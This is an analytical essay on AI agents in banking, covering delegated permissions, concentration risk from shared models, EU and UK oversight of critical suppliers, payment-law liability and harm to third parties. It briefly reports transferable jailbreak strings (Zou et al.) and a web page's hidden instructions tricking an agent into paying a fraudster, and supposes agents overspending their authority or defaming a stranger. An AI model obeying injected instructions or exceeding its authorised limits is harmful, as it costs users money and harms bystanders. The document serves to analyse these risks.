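An agent limited to a list of approved tools can still do too much with one of them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose that authority should narrow at each step, with an agent passing on only the permissions a subtask needs. If the refunds agent asked another agent to read a receipt, the second agent would have access to that receipt only until it finished the task, and it could not make payments. A fraudster who took control of the second agent could then do little with it.

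Narrowing each permission isn't enough if the agent can hand out many of them. Suppose the refunds agent may pay out £500,000 a day and gives ten helpers a daily limit of £250,000 each. Each helper has half the agent's limit, but together they can pay out £2.5 million a day. The payments tool therefore has to count all the helpers' payments against a single limit. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that organisations mathematically verify the combined effect of their permissions before they deploy an agent.

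The basic technique dates back to at least 2014, when Google researchers described "macaroons", digital credentials that a holder can restrict, but not widen, before passing them on. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to tools, is less precise. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. The over-broad accounts that Guda and colleagues found in their identity-checking system had a similar cause. The firm's access controls suited employees with defined jobs and offered no routine way to limit a login to one agent's task. Even well-designed permissions can't retrieve data that an agent has already sent, such as a passport photograph.

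Signed records would help establish who delegated what. In the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that delegates a task checks the result, signs a report on it with a cryptographic key so that later changes can be detected, and passes the report up the chain. The bank would check the signed report from the vendor's agent and confirm that the vendor could monitor the identity service, rather than monitoring the service directly. Responsibility would follow the contracts, as in ordinary subcontracting, so the vendor couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the service.

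The bank could use such a record to find out which company received the photograph, but only afterwards. The signature would prove who made the report, but not that the report was true or that using the service was sensible. Google's A2A protocol also has no standard place for a chain of signatures, according to Tomašev and colleagues. Their paper proposes a design for narrowing permissions and signing records, but reports no experiments on either.

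They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money, so under the first option the company behind it would accept the liability, and the bank could recover only what that company can pay. The second option is more useful to the bank. The agent could stop before using any service that wasn't on the list, and an employee could decide whether to approve the service, find another way to check the customer or refuse the payment. If nobody replies, the agent should treat that as a refusal, which is the rule in data protection law when a processor asks for specific authorisation.

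## What if many firms depend on the same few models?

Outsourcing law assumes that a firm can leave a bad supplier. If the refunds agent keeps making mistakes and its vendor can't fix them, the bank should be able to buy another agent or give the work back to employees. But another vendor's agent may run on the same foundation model. If most other banks use that model too, one fault or outage can affect them all at once. Regulators call this concentration risk, the danger that arises when one or many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

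In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of UK financial firms about AI, the three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. A newer survey by the same regulators found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). That figure shows how much firms rely on outside providers for important work, but not whether they rely on the same ones.

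### The duty to plan an exit

Before a bank buys technology for a critical or important function, Article 29 of DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank would have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. If the supplier may subcontract, the bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service.

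Article 28 also requires the bank to have an exit plan. The bank must be able to leave the supplier without interrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or harming its service to customers. It must also test the plan and review it periodically. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to plan for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier has failed and can't help with the move.

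None of this forbids concentration. A bank may properly conclude that the best supplier is the one every other bank uses. Article 29 concerns the bank's own dependence, so the bank doesn't have to count how many competitors use the same supplier, and it would struggle to find out.

Many firms already doubt that they could leave their providers. Waghmare and Sufi cite a European Central Bank analysis of data from the end of 2023, in which 82% of externally outsourced critical functions were difficult or impossible to substitute. That figure covers outsourcing of every kind and mostly predates AI agents.

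### Changing the model

Changing the refunds agent's model may take one line of code, because many providers offer similar interfaces. Getting the agent to do the same job afterwards takes longer.

The first difficulty is that the agent's instructions were written and adjusted for the old model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation, and found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. The formats that suited one model were a poor guide to what would suit another. Newer models probably tolerate such changes much better, but an agent's long instructions give them more to misread.

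The bank then has to test the new combination. Waghmare and Sufi's software accepts a replacement supplier only if it gives the expected answer in every test case. That is reasonable for a sanctions check but far too strict for a model. If the old agent got 1% of refund requests wrong, it would itself fail about 50 cases in a test of 5,000. The bank needs a looser standard, such as no more mistakes than before and no new cluster of wrongly refused customers.

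The agent's permissions also depend on the old model. The bank may let the agent pay up to £50 without approval because it has made few mistakes at that level. The new model has no such record, so the bank would be wise to lower the limit for a few weeks. Finally, people have to approve the change. The bank must investigate the new provider, authorise it to handle personal data and enter it in the register, and the responsible senior manager will want to see the test results.

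Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long it takes a bank to replace a model. Waghmare and Sufi tested replacements for an agent's tools, but not for its model. In a 2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, only 11% had changed model providers in the past year. Most of the rest had moved to a newer model from the same company. This could mean that switching is hard or that customers were satisfied. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which sells AI models.

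By a rough estimate, testing a new model takes less time than contracting with its provider. If the model gets 2% of 5,000 past requests wrong, software can pick out the 100 mistakes, and an employee who spends five minutes on each will finish in little more than a working day. Investigating a provider and negotiating its contract could take months, but the bank can do most of that in advance by keeping a second provider under contract and running the same tests on its model every quarter.

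A bank that buys its agent from a vendor can't switch models itself, because the vendor chooses the model. But it can ask the vendor to keep a second model ready, and it can ask a rival vendor which model its agent uses before treating that agent as a substitute. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) makes the more general point that a firm has to consider the underlying model developer even when its contract is with another software company.

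### When the model becomes unavailable

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for more than four hours after the company installed monitoring software that overloaded its systems. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month receives about 60 in that time. Those requests could wait, since the refund deadline is the end of the next business day.

A longer loss is much more serious. If the bank has kept four of the 20 employees who used to do the work, they can handle 2,000 requests a month, and the backlog grows by 8,000 a month until the bank hires more people or gets another agent working.

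Providers can also withdraw access deliberately. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, announced that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf was in the same position as an agent vendor, and its customers had no part in the dispute. Anthropic's later commitment to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model wouldn't obviously help in such a case, because Anthropic was still selling the models to others.

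Governments may also force firms to stop using a model. American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). These questions don't amount to a ban, but a bank that uses such AI should probably know what it would replace it with. The same article describes supervisors at the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

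Having a second provider doesn't always help. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, an internet company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A bank that planned to switch from one to the other could have lost access to both because of a failure at a company it had never dealt with. Competing models may also share a point of failure if they run in the same cloud company's data centres.

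Exit plans can also fail together. Suppose twenty banks use one model and all name the same second provider as their backup. Each bank tests its plan alone, and each test succeeds. When the first provider fails, all twenty switch at once, along with thousands of other companies. The second provider may not have enough computers for them all, which no bank could have discovered from its own test.

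Failures at suppliers are already common in finance. The European supervisory authorities counted 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which 29% came from failures at third parties, according to Waghmare and Sufi. Denis Beau of the French central bank said that 60% of serious reported incidents in France were directly or indirectly connected with outside providers, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). The French figure is higher partly because it includes indirect connections. The article also mentions outages at Google Cloud in October 2026 and at Microsoft in November.

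### When every agent makes the same mistake

A shared model's errors can be harder to notice than an outage. The model could keep wrongly refusing the same kind of customer at every bank while all the systems appear to be working. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks at the same time.

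Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

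*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, reaches a similar result using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This also matters to a bank that uses a second model to check the first one's refusals, since the second may share the first one's mistakes and so fail to catch them.

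Both studies rely largely on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now old. Some of the agreement may also be spurious, because public tests contain questions with incorrect official answers, and two models that both answer such a question correctly will appear to share a mistake. Agents' instructions, tools and documents also differ from bank to bank, which should make their mistakes more varied. The studies are good evidence that models from different companies aren't independent, but a bank can't use them to work out how often two refunds agents would refuse the same customer.

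Deliberate attacks may also carry over from one model to another. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models not used in the search. The attacks worked up to 84% of the time on two OpenAI models and 66% on one of Google's, but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. A fraudster who finds wording that gets past one bank's refunds agent would try it on other banks' agents. Claude 2's low figure shows that using a different model can sometimes protect a firm.

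### Twenty banks and one fault

Suppose that twenty banks use refunds agents, and that each bank has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year. Any relationship between the failures affects how they are distributed, but not the expected number.

If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in one year is about 1.6 in a trillion. This is the sum, for every *k* from 10 to 20, of C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of twenty. If a single fault in a shared model causes every failure, either no bank fails or all twenty do, so the chance of ten or more failures is 2%. The table adds two cases in which the banks divide evenly among several models, each with an independent 2% chance of a fault.

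| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | At least one bank fails | Ten or more fail | All twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.4 | 33% | 1.6 in a trillion | Practically nil |
| Four models, five banks each | 0.4 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 1.6 in ten million |
| Two models, ten banks each | 0.4 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| One shared model | 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Moving from one model to two doubles the chance that ten or more banks fail, because a fault in either model could cause it, though it makes the loss of all twenty much less likely. With four models, both risks fall sharply, but only if the models fail independently, which the studies of correlated errors give reason to doubt.

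Even a small shared risk matters. If only a tenth of each bank's 2% risk came from the common model, the chance of ten or more failures would be about 0.2%, more than a billion times what it would be if the banks failed independently.

A good record is also weak evidence of safety when banks share a model. If failures were independent, twenty banks would have less than a 2% chance of going ten years without a failure. If a single shared fault made them all fail together, the chance would be 82%, even though each bank's risk is the same in both cases. A supervisor who saw a decade without failures might therefore wrongly conclude that the agents were very reliable.

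Sharing a model can still be reasonable, because a large provider may spend far more on testing and security than a small one. If the most popular model cut each bank's yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the expected number of failures would halve, and customers on average would be better off. For refunds, a regulator might well accept a 1% chance of a very bad year in exchange for fewer expected failures. It should be more reluctant where one failure makes others more likely.

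A refund agent's wrong refusal at one bank usually doesn't cause another at the next, but trading agents may sell because other agents are selling. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how strongly their actions affect one another and how much infrastructure they share. His argument uses a theoretical model, which he says the paper's small empirical study doesn't validate.

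### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

No single bank can see or fix a dependence it shares with its competitors. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial regulators direct powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system.

The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate these suppliers. They start from the registers in which firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sets out the four criteria: the effect of a large failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, how much each part of the financial sector depends on it, and how easily firms could replace it.

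With this method, the authorities will underestimate how many banks depend on an AI model if a bank's register names the agent vendor but not the company whose model the vendor uses. The duty to register subcontractors that underpin a service should correct this if banks and vendors apply it to models.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring cloud providers since 2018, and in 2021 it concluded that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers in 2023, and the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026.

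By early December 2026 the position was as follows.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Others | Include IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Tata Consultancy Services | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
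| Specialist model developers | None | None |

The Treasury added the last five names to the British list on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's cloud company is on both lists, but neither regime named it for Google's own foundation models. Morgan Lewis expects overseers to examine how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors, which may give some indirect protection to banks that reach a model through a designated cloud company.

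In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. Less than four weeks before that deadline, the Treasury had dealt with the cloud providers but not the specialist AI companies.

The EU may be the first to bring specialist AI developers under this kind of oversight. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that these developers would probably meet the criteria in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, but the authorities have set no timetable.

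### What the overseers can do

Both regimes concern whether a supplier can keep its services running and recover when they fail. In the EU, the overseers can demand information from a supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier rejects a recommendation, it must explain why, and the overseers can publish its refusal. As a last resort, supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

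British suppliers must test their response to disruptive scenarios and report incidents in stages, as Thomas explains in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They must also assess themselves every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The regulators can make and enforce rules for them.

Oversight alone doesn't compensate anyone. If a designated model provider's fault left twenty banks with £8 million losses, regulators could make the provider improve its systems, but the banks would still depend on their contracts to recover anything. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that the regime "complements, but does not replace" the existing outsourcing rules, and that designation isn't the same as authorisation.

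Some suppliers may blur that distinction. Morgan Lewis expects designated companies to argue that direct oversight should reassure their customers, and to try to adapt customers' own controls to it. A bank that gave up its audit rights in return for that reassurance would rely on an overseer that had never examined its refunds agent.

The more serious limit is that direct oversight currently deals much better with a model becoming unavailable than with one that is consistently wrong. The FCA describes British oversight as limited to the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK firms. A model that answers every request within a second could easily pass a resilience test even if it refuses the same innocent customers at twenty banks.

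### Foreign suppliers and expert supervisors

Most leading model providers are American, and European regulators have limited power outside Europe. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how far the EU can control cloud providers, even where it has designated their European subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms may keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months. But the overseers may inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object.

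The UK has designated some American companies directly, including Bloomberg L.P. and BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. Its regulators signed a cooperation agreement with the European authorities in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The agreement should reduce duplicated work, but it gives neither side any power in California.

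European regulators' strongest power over a supplier is that they can order their own banks to stop using it. That threat is weakest when many banks depend on the same supplier. If hundreds of banks rely on one model and can't quickly replace it, ordering them to leave would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, and the provider knows this. A workable exit plan therefore protects the individual bank and also makes the regulator's threat believable.

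Regulators may also lack expertise. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each designated company. Like auditors, these supervisors may know far more about data centres than about language models. UK regulators can bring in outside experts to review a supplier, which helps if those experts are independent of the few companies that employ most of the specialists.

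The slow pace of designation is another problem. Five years passed between the Financial Policy Committee's warning and the first British designations. The cloud providers were still the obvious candidates by then, but a list of critical model providers drawn up in 2021 would have been nearly useless by 2026.

### Stress tests for AI

The Treasury Committee also recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests, which would show how firms would cope with an imagined shock. Stress tests could look for both kinds of danger, but each kind would need a different test design.

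To simulate an outage, the regulators could tell all twenty banks at once that a particular model will be unavailable for a month. Each bank would have to show which agents would stop, how many requests its staff could handle and which provider it would turn to. If fifteen banks name the same provider, the regulators could ask it how much spare capacity it has.

The regulators could look for shared mistakes by sending the same few thousand difficult refund requests to every bank's agent and comparing the wrong answers. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing conduct after the event no longer manages the risks of autonomous AI effectively. Their objection is especially strong for shared faults, because investigators working separately at twenty banks could each find a small mistake without anyone noticing that it was the same one.

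One advantage of a shared fault is that any bank can discover it for the rest. One bank that checks 100 refusals will probably miss a mistake that affects 0.5% of them, but if twenty banks each check 100, the chance that at least one finds it is more than 99.9%. This helps only if the bank that finds the mistake recognises it as the model's and tells somebody. Designated suppliers in the UK must communicate promptly with regulators and with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. No such duty yet applies to a specialist model developer, so the other banks may have to find the mistake themselves.

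## What if the agent does not work for a regulated firm?

All twenty banks in the last example owed their customers a duty, whichever model they used. When no licensed firm put the agent to work, there is no such duty for the outsourcing rule to preserve. Suppose a customer gives a personal AI agent the password to her bank account and asks it to pay her bills and find a better savings rate. She chose the agent, set its goal and can stop using it, while the bank only holds the account.

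British outsourcing rules don't cover a customer's personal agent, because the customer, not the bank, would otherwise decide what to buy or pay. American guidance is slightly less clear. In 2021 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC proposed to state that a "business arrangement" generally excludes customer relationships. They removed that sentence from the final text in 2023 to reduce ambiguity, since some business relationships have features of a customer relationship, so the guidance doesn't expressly exclude customers. But it would be strange to treat the company behind a personal agent as the bank's third party when the bank has never dealt with it. If the bank signs an agreement that gives that company access to accounts, the two have a business arrangement and the guidance applies.

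American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that it is still unclear how a bank can confirm that an agent has authority to act, and who absorbs the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

### Why American banks restricted outside agents

In October 2026 several large American banks refused to let outside agents make payments. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes their policies. Citi doesn't allow third-party agents to log in to accounts or carry out transactions, though customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents while it builds its own protective tools. *Big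 Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by mid-October four of the biggest American banks were turning away agents that tried to use a customer's login.

The restrictions don't keep every agent out. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* cites an Axios report that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, in breach of the bank's terms.

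Banks have good security reasons for these policies, but also a commercial one. The average American current account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move the money to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn about $400 a year at 4% instead of $10. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, so the banks' concerns are more than an excuse, but banks that decide which agents may move deposits are still judging their own competitors.

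### What the new account terms say

In November several banks answered the second question in their terms. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents and covers "your responsibility for the actions of third-party AI agents acting on your behalf". Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a clause on third-party AI tools that took effect on 24 November.

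*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises TechCrunch's report on the changes. Under Citi's terms, if an agent leaks a customer's password or gets hacked, the customer is responsible for what the hackers do. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks said they would not reverse transactions that automated assistants had started, even mistaken ones. Citi exempts its own AI agents from the added liability, so a customer's risk depends partly on whose agent she uses.

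There is a reasonable case for that exemption. Citi chose and tested its own agent, so the ordinary rule that a firm answers for its suppliers fits well. Citi had no chance to vet an agent the customer found. But the exemption also gives customers a strong reason to choose Citi's agent over a rival that might move their savings elsewhere.

In early December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers. California has not announced any finding. Federal bank regulators, by contrast, spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and a group of state attorneys general asked Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

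### When has a customer authorised a payment?

Account terms are only part of the answer, because payment law limits what a bank can put in them. Suppose the customer tells her agent to buy a used laptop for up to $200, but it finds a much better one and pays $2,000 from her account.

In the United States, the main rule is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If someone makes an unauthorised transfer with a customer's card or password, she loses at most $50, provided she reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning of it. Her liability rises if she waits longer. So the result depends on what "unauthorised" means, which Regulation E settles in three steps:

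1. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it.
2. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave that person her card or password, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.
3. The official commentary applies the second step to people who exceed their authority. If she lets a relative spend $200 and he spends $2,000, she is fully liable.

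*AI in banking*, by the banking software company Backbase, gives the example of someone who hands a colleague a payment card to buy a sandwich. The colleague buys a Tesla instead, and the bank doesn't have to pay for it.

The same result probably follows for an AI agent, although the regulation refers to a "person" and an agent isn't one. If the agent is only the customer's tool, she made the transfer herself. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her password. Either way, the bank owes her nothing, and she must try to return the expensive laptop.

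Citi's reported terms look vulnerable in cases of hacking, because a customer who gives her password to an agent's provider hasn't given it to a hacker who steals it. The 1978 Act also voids any agreement in which a customer waives her rights under it. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer regulator, issued non-binding advice that a bank couldn't rely on a term that removed Regulation E's protection because the customer had shared her account details with a third party. Regulation E caps even a careless customer's liability, so a bank couldn't avoid the cap by arguing that she invited the theft by sharing her password.

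Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. A record that somebody used her login doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. If she had permitted a payment of £200, she could argue that she never consented to one of £2,000. The bank would reply that it received a correct login and couldn't have known about her private limit.

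If she wins that argument, the bank must refund her unless it proves fraud or proves that she broke her duties as an account holder, either deliberately or through gross negligence. Giving the agent her password was deliberate, so a clear ban in the bank's terms would hurt her case. But she only has to follow terms that are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A British bank that banned outside agents but allowed its own would have to justify the difference.

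The table applies both sets of rules to four versions of the case. Courts have not yet decided such cases, so the results are interpretations of the rules.

| What happens | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends with the password she gave it | She bears the loss | Disputed, and depends on her consent and the bank's terms |
| The agent overspends after she told the bank to stop it | The bank bears the loss, or most of it | The bank normally refunds her |
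| A hacker steals the password from the agent's provider | Probably capped at $50 if she reports it quickly | The bank refunds her, unless it proves a deliberate or grossly negligent breach |
| A fraudster's web page tricks the agent into paying him | Unclear, but she may well bear the loss | Unclear |

The last case, in which an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page, is the hardest. Regulation E protects a customer if a fraudster steals her password and makes the payment himself, but generally not if he persuades her to make it. The hidden instructions resemble persuasion, because the agent she authorised made the payment, even though she never saw the page. Lawyers expect customers' agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, and a dispute over hidden instructions seems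 a likely place for it to start.

She can also claim against the agent's provider, but this may be worth little. If she pays $20 a month and the provider's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, she can recover at most $240 of the $1,800 overspend.

She would do better with a limit that the agent can't exceed. If she gives it a prepaid card with $200 on it, the $2,000 payment fails. British banks already support something similar, called variable recurring payments. The customer approves a maximum amount in advance, and the bank rejects anything above it. A bank that bans agents from making any payments also prevents the overspend, but it pushes some customers back to sharing passwords, which puts no limit on what the agent can spend.

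### Bringing a regulated firm back in

Variable recurring payments work through companies that British law calls payment initiation service providers. When a customer asks, these companies start a payment from her account at another bank. They must have FCA authorisation and either professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. If a payment was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds her, then can recover the money from the payment initiation company if that company was responsible.

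This solves much of the problem for customers' agents. Somebody solvent can pay the customer, and the bank has legal recourse without needing a contract. A company whose agent logs in to British accounts and makes payments may already need this authorisation, whatever it calls its product. California's consumer services secretary, Rohit Chopra, similarly said in November that state licensing rules still apply to companies that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). So some agents that seem to work for no regulated firm may belong to companies that should have had a licence.

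The British system has a gap too. It protects her against payments she didn't authorise, but if she approved a limit of £2,000 and the agent bought a bad laptop for £1,900, the payment was authorised and the bank owes her nothing.

### Is the purchase itself binding?

The customer may still be able to cancel the purchase, which is between her and the shop. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws that have no force until a country enacts them, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law contains an unusually direct rule on unexpected actions.

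The model law first attributes an automated system's action to a party, using any method the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, here the customer. The shop still can't rely on the action if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect it.

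The second condition fails for the $2,000 laptop, because shops sell laptops at that price every day and this shop couldn't see her instructions. If the agent had ordered forty identical laptops for delivery to a small flat, the shop should probably have asked whether she meant it. The first condition may also become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known, since a customer who has read about agents overspending can less easily call the overspending unexpected.

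A Singapore case shows how much the second condition can matter. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused its software to close out some customers' positions by buying ether for them from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. Because both sides had used automated systems, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. Under the UNCITRAL rule, a court could also consider what B2C2 should reasonably have known, and such a high price is easy to notice. But the trades happened within seconds, and the rule leaves some doubt about when a party must have noticed.

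The rule is sensible for obvious mistakes but gives little protection against plausible ones, which are more common. It also helps only the two parties to a contract.

### A small business and a stranger

Suppose a plumbing company with three employees uses an agent to chase unpaid bills. The agent mistakes a woman for a customer with the same name. It finds her new employer online and emails the employer to say that she owes £900 and has ignored six reminders. The employer withdraws its job offer, which costs her £20,000.

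She has no contract with the company and had never heard of it. The company needs no financial licence to collect its own unpaid bills, so no supervisor checked its agent beforehand, and the company has no authorisation for a supervisor to withdraw. An employee might have installed the agent without the company's knowledge. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have unapproved agents in use, and argue that directors ought to know about the resulting harm whether or not they know about the agents.

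The injured woman has several possible claims in English law:

- Defamation may suit her best. She generally doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must show serious harm to her reputation, and a withdrawn job offer is good evidence of it. The company might argue that no human published the email. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google hadn't published the extracts that its search engine generated automatically. The plumbing company is in a weaker position, because it set its agent to write to people on its behalf.
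- Data protection law applies to almost every business that handles personal data, with or without a licence. The company has to keep that data accurate. She can demand a correction, and claim compensation for both financial loss and distress unless the company proves that it was not in any way responsible.
- A negligence claim faces the usual restrictions on financial losses, and a product liability claim would fail because nobody was injured and nothing was damaged.

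Even an "unregulated" business owes legal duties, and the Information Commissioner can investigate it. But the Commissioner oversees millions of businesses and will seldom notice one email, and a fine wouldn't go to the woman who lost the job.

The larger problem is that the company may be unable to pay. If it has £5,000 and no insurance, she can win £20,000 but collect at most £5,000, because a limited company's owners usually don't have to pay its debts. If the company is insured and becomes insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets her claim directly from the insurer, but only for losses the policy covers, and some insurers have started to exclude AI.

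Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would spare her from proving carelessness, but it wouldn't give the company the money to pay her. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question, and warn that it would discourage the use of agents if businesses had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The law dealt with a similar problem for cars by making insurance compulsory. In the UK, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau also compensates people injured by uninsured drivers, but no such body exists for AI agents.

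### Can a stranger challenge what an agent did?

Before she can claim anything, the woman has to find out that an agent wrote the email, who was running it and where to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how well public documents on agents explain such things. It covers 63 items published since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One of the researchers coded whether each item clearly described particular functions, partially described them, left them unclear or showed that they were absent.

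| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(One item fell outside the question about repair.) Thirty items clearly showed that an agent could affect people other than its user, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. It was a general article on designing AI that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent.

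These figures don't measure how many agents lack a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose items with plenty of technical detail, no second coder checked the results, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. A paper on how well an agent books flights is also unlikely to explain how a passenger can appeal. The 17 other sources are the fairer test, and among them only that general article clearly described a way to challenge an action.

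An unpublished procedure is of little use to a stranger. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company may hold a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no reference number and no way to ask for a correction. They suggest that she may need to know only what the agent did that involved her, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to request a correction. The plumbing company's agent could put most of this at the bottom of each email at almost no cost.

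### Would certifying agents help?

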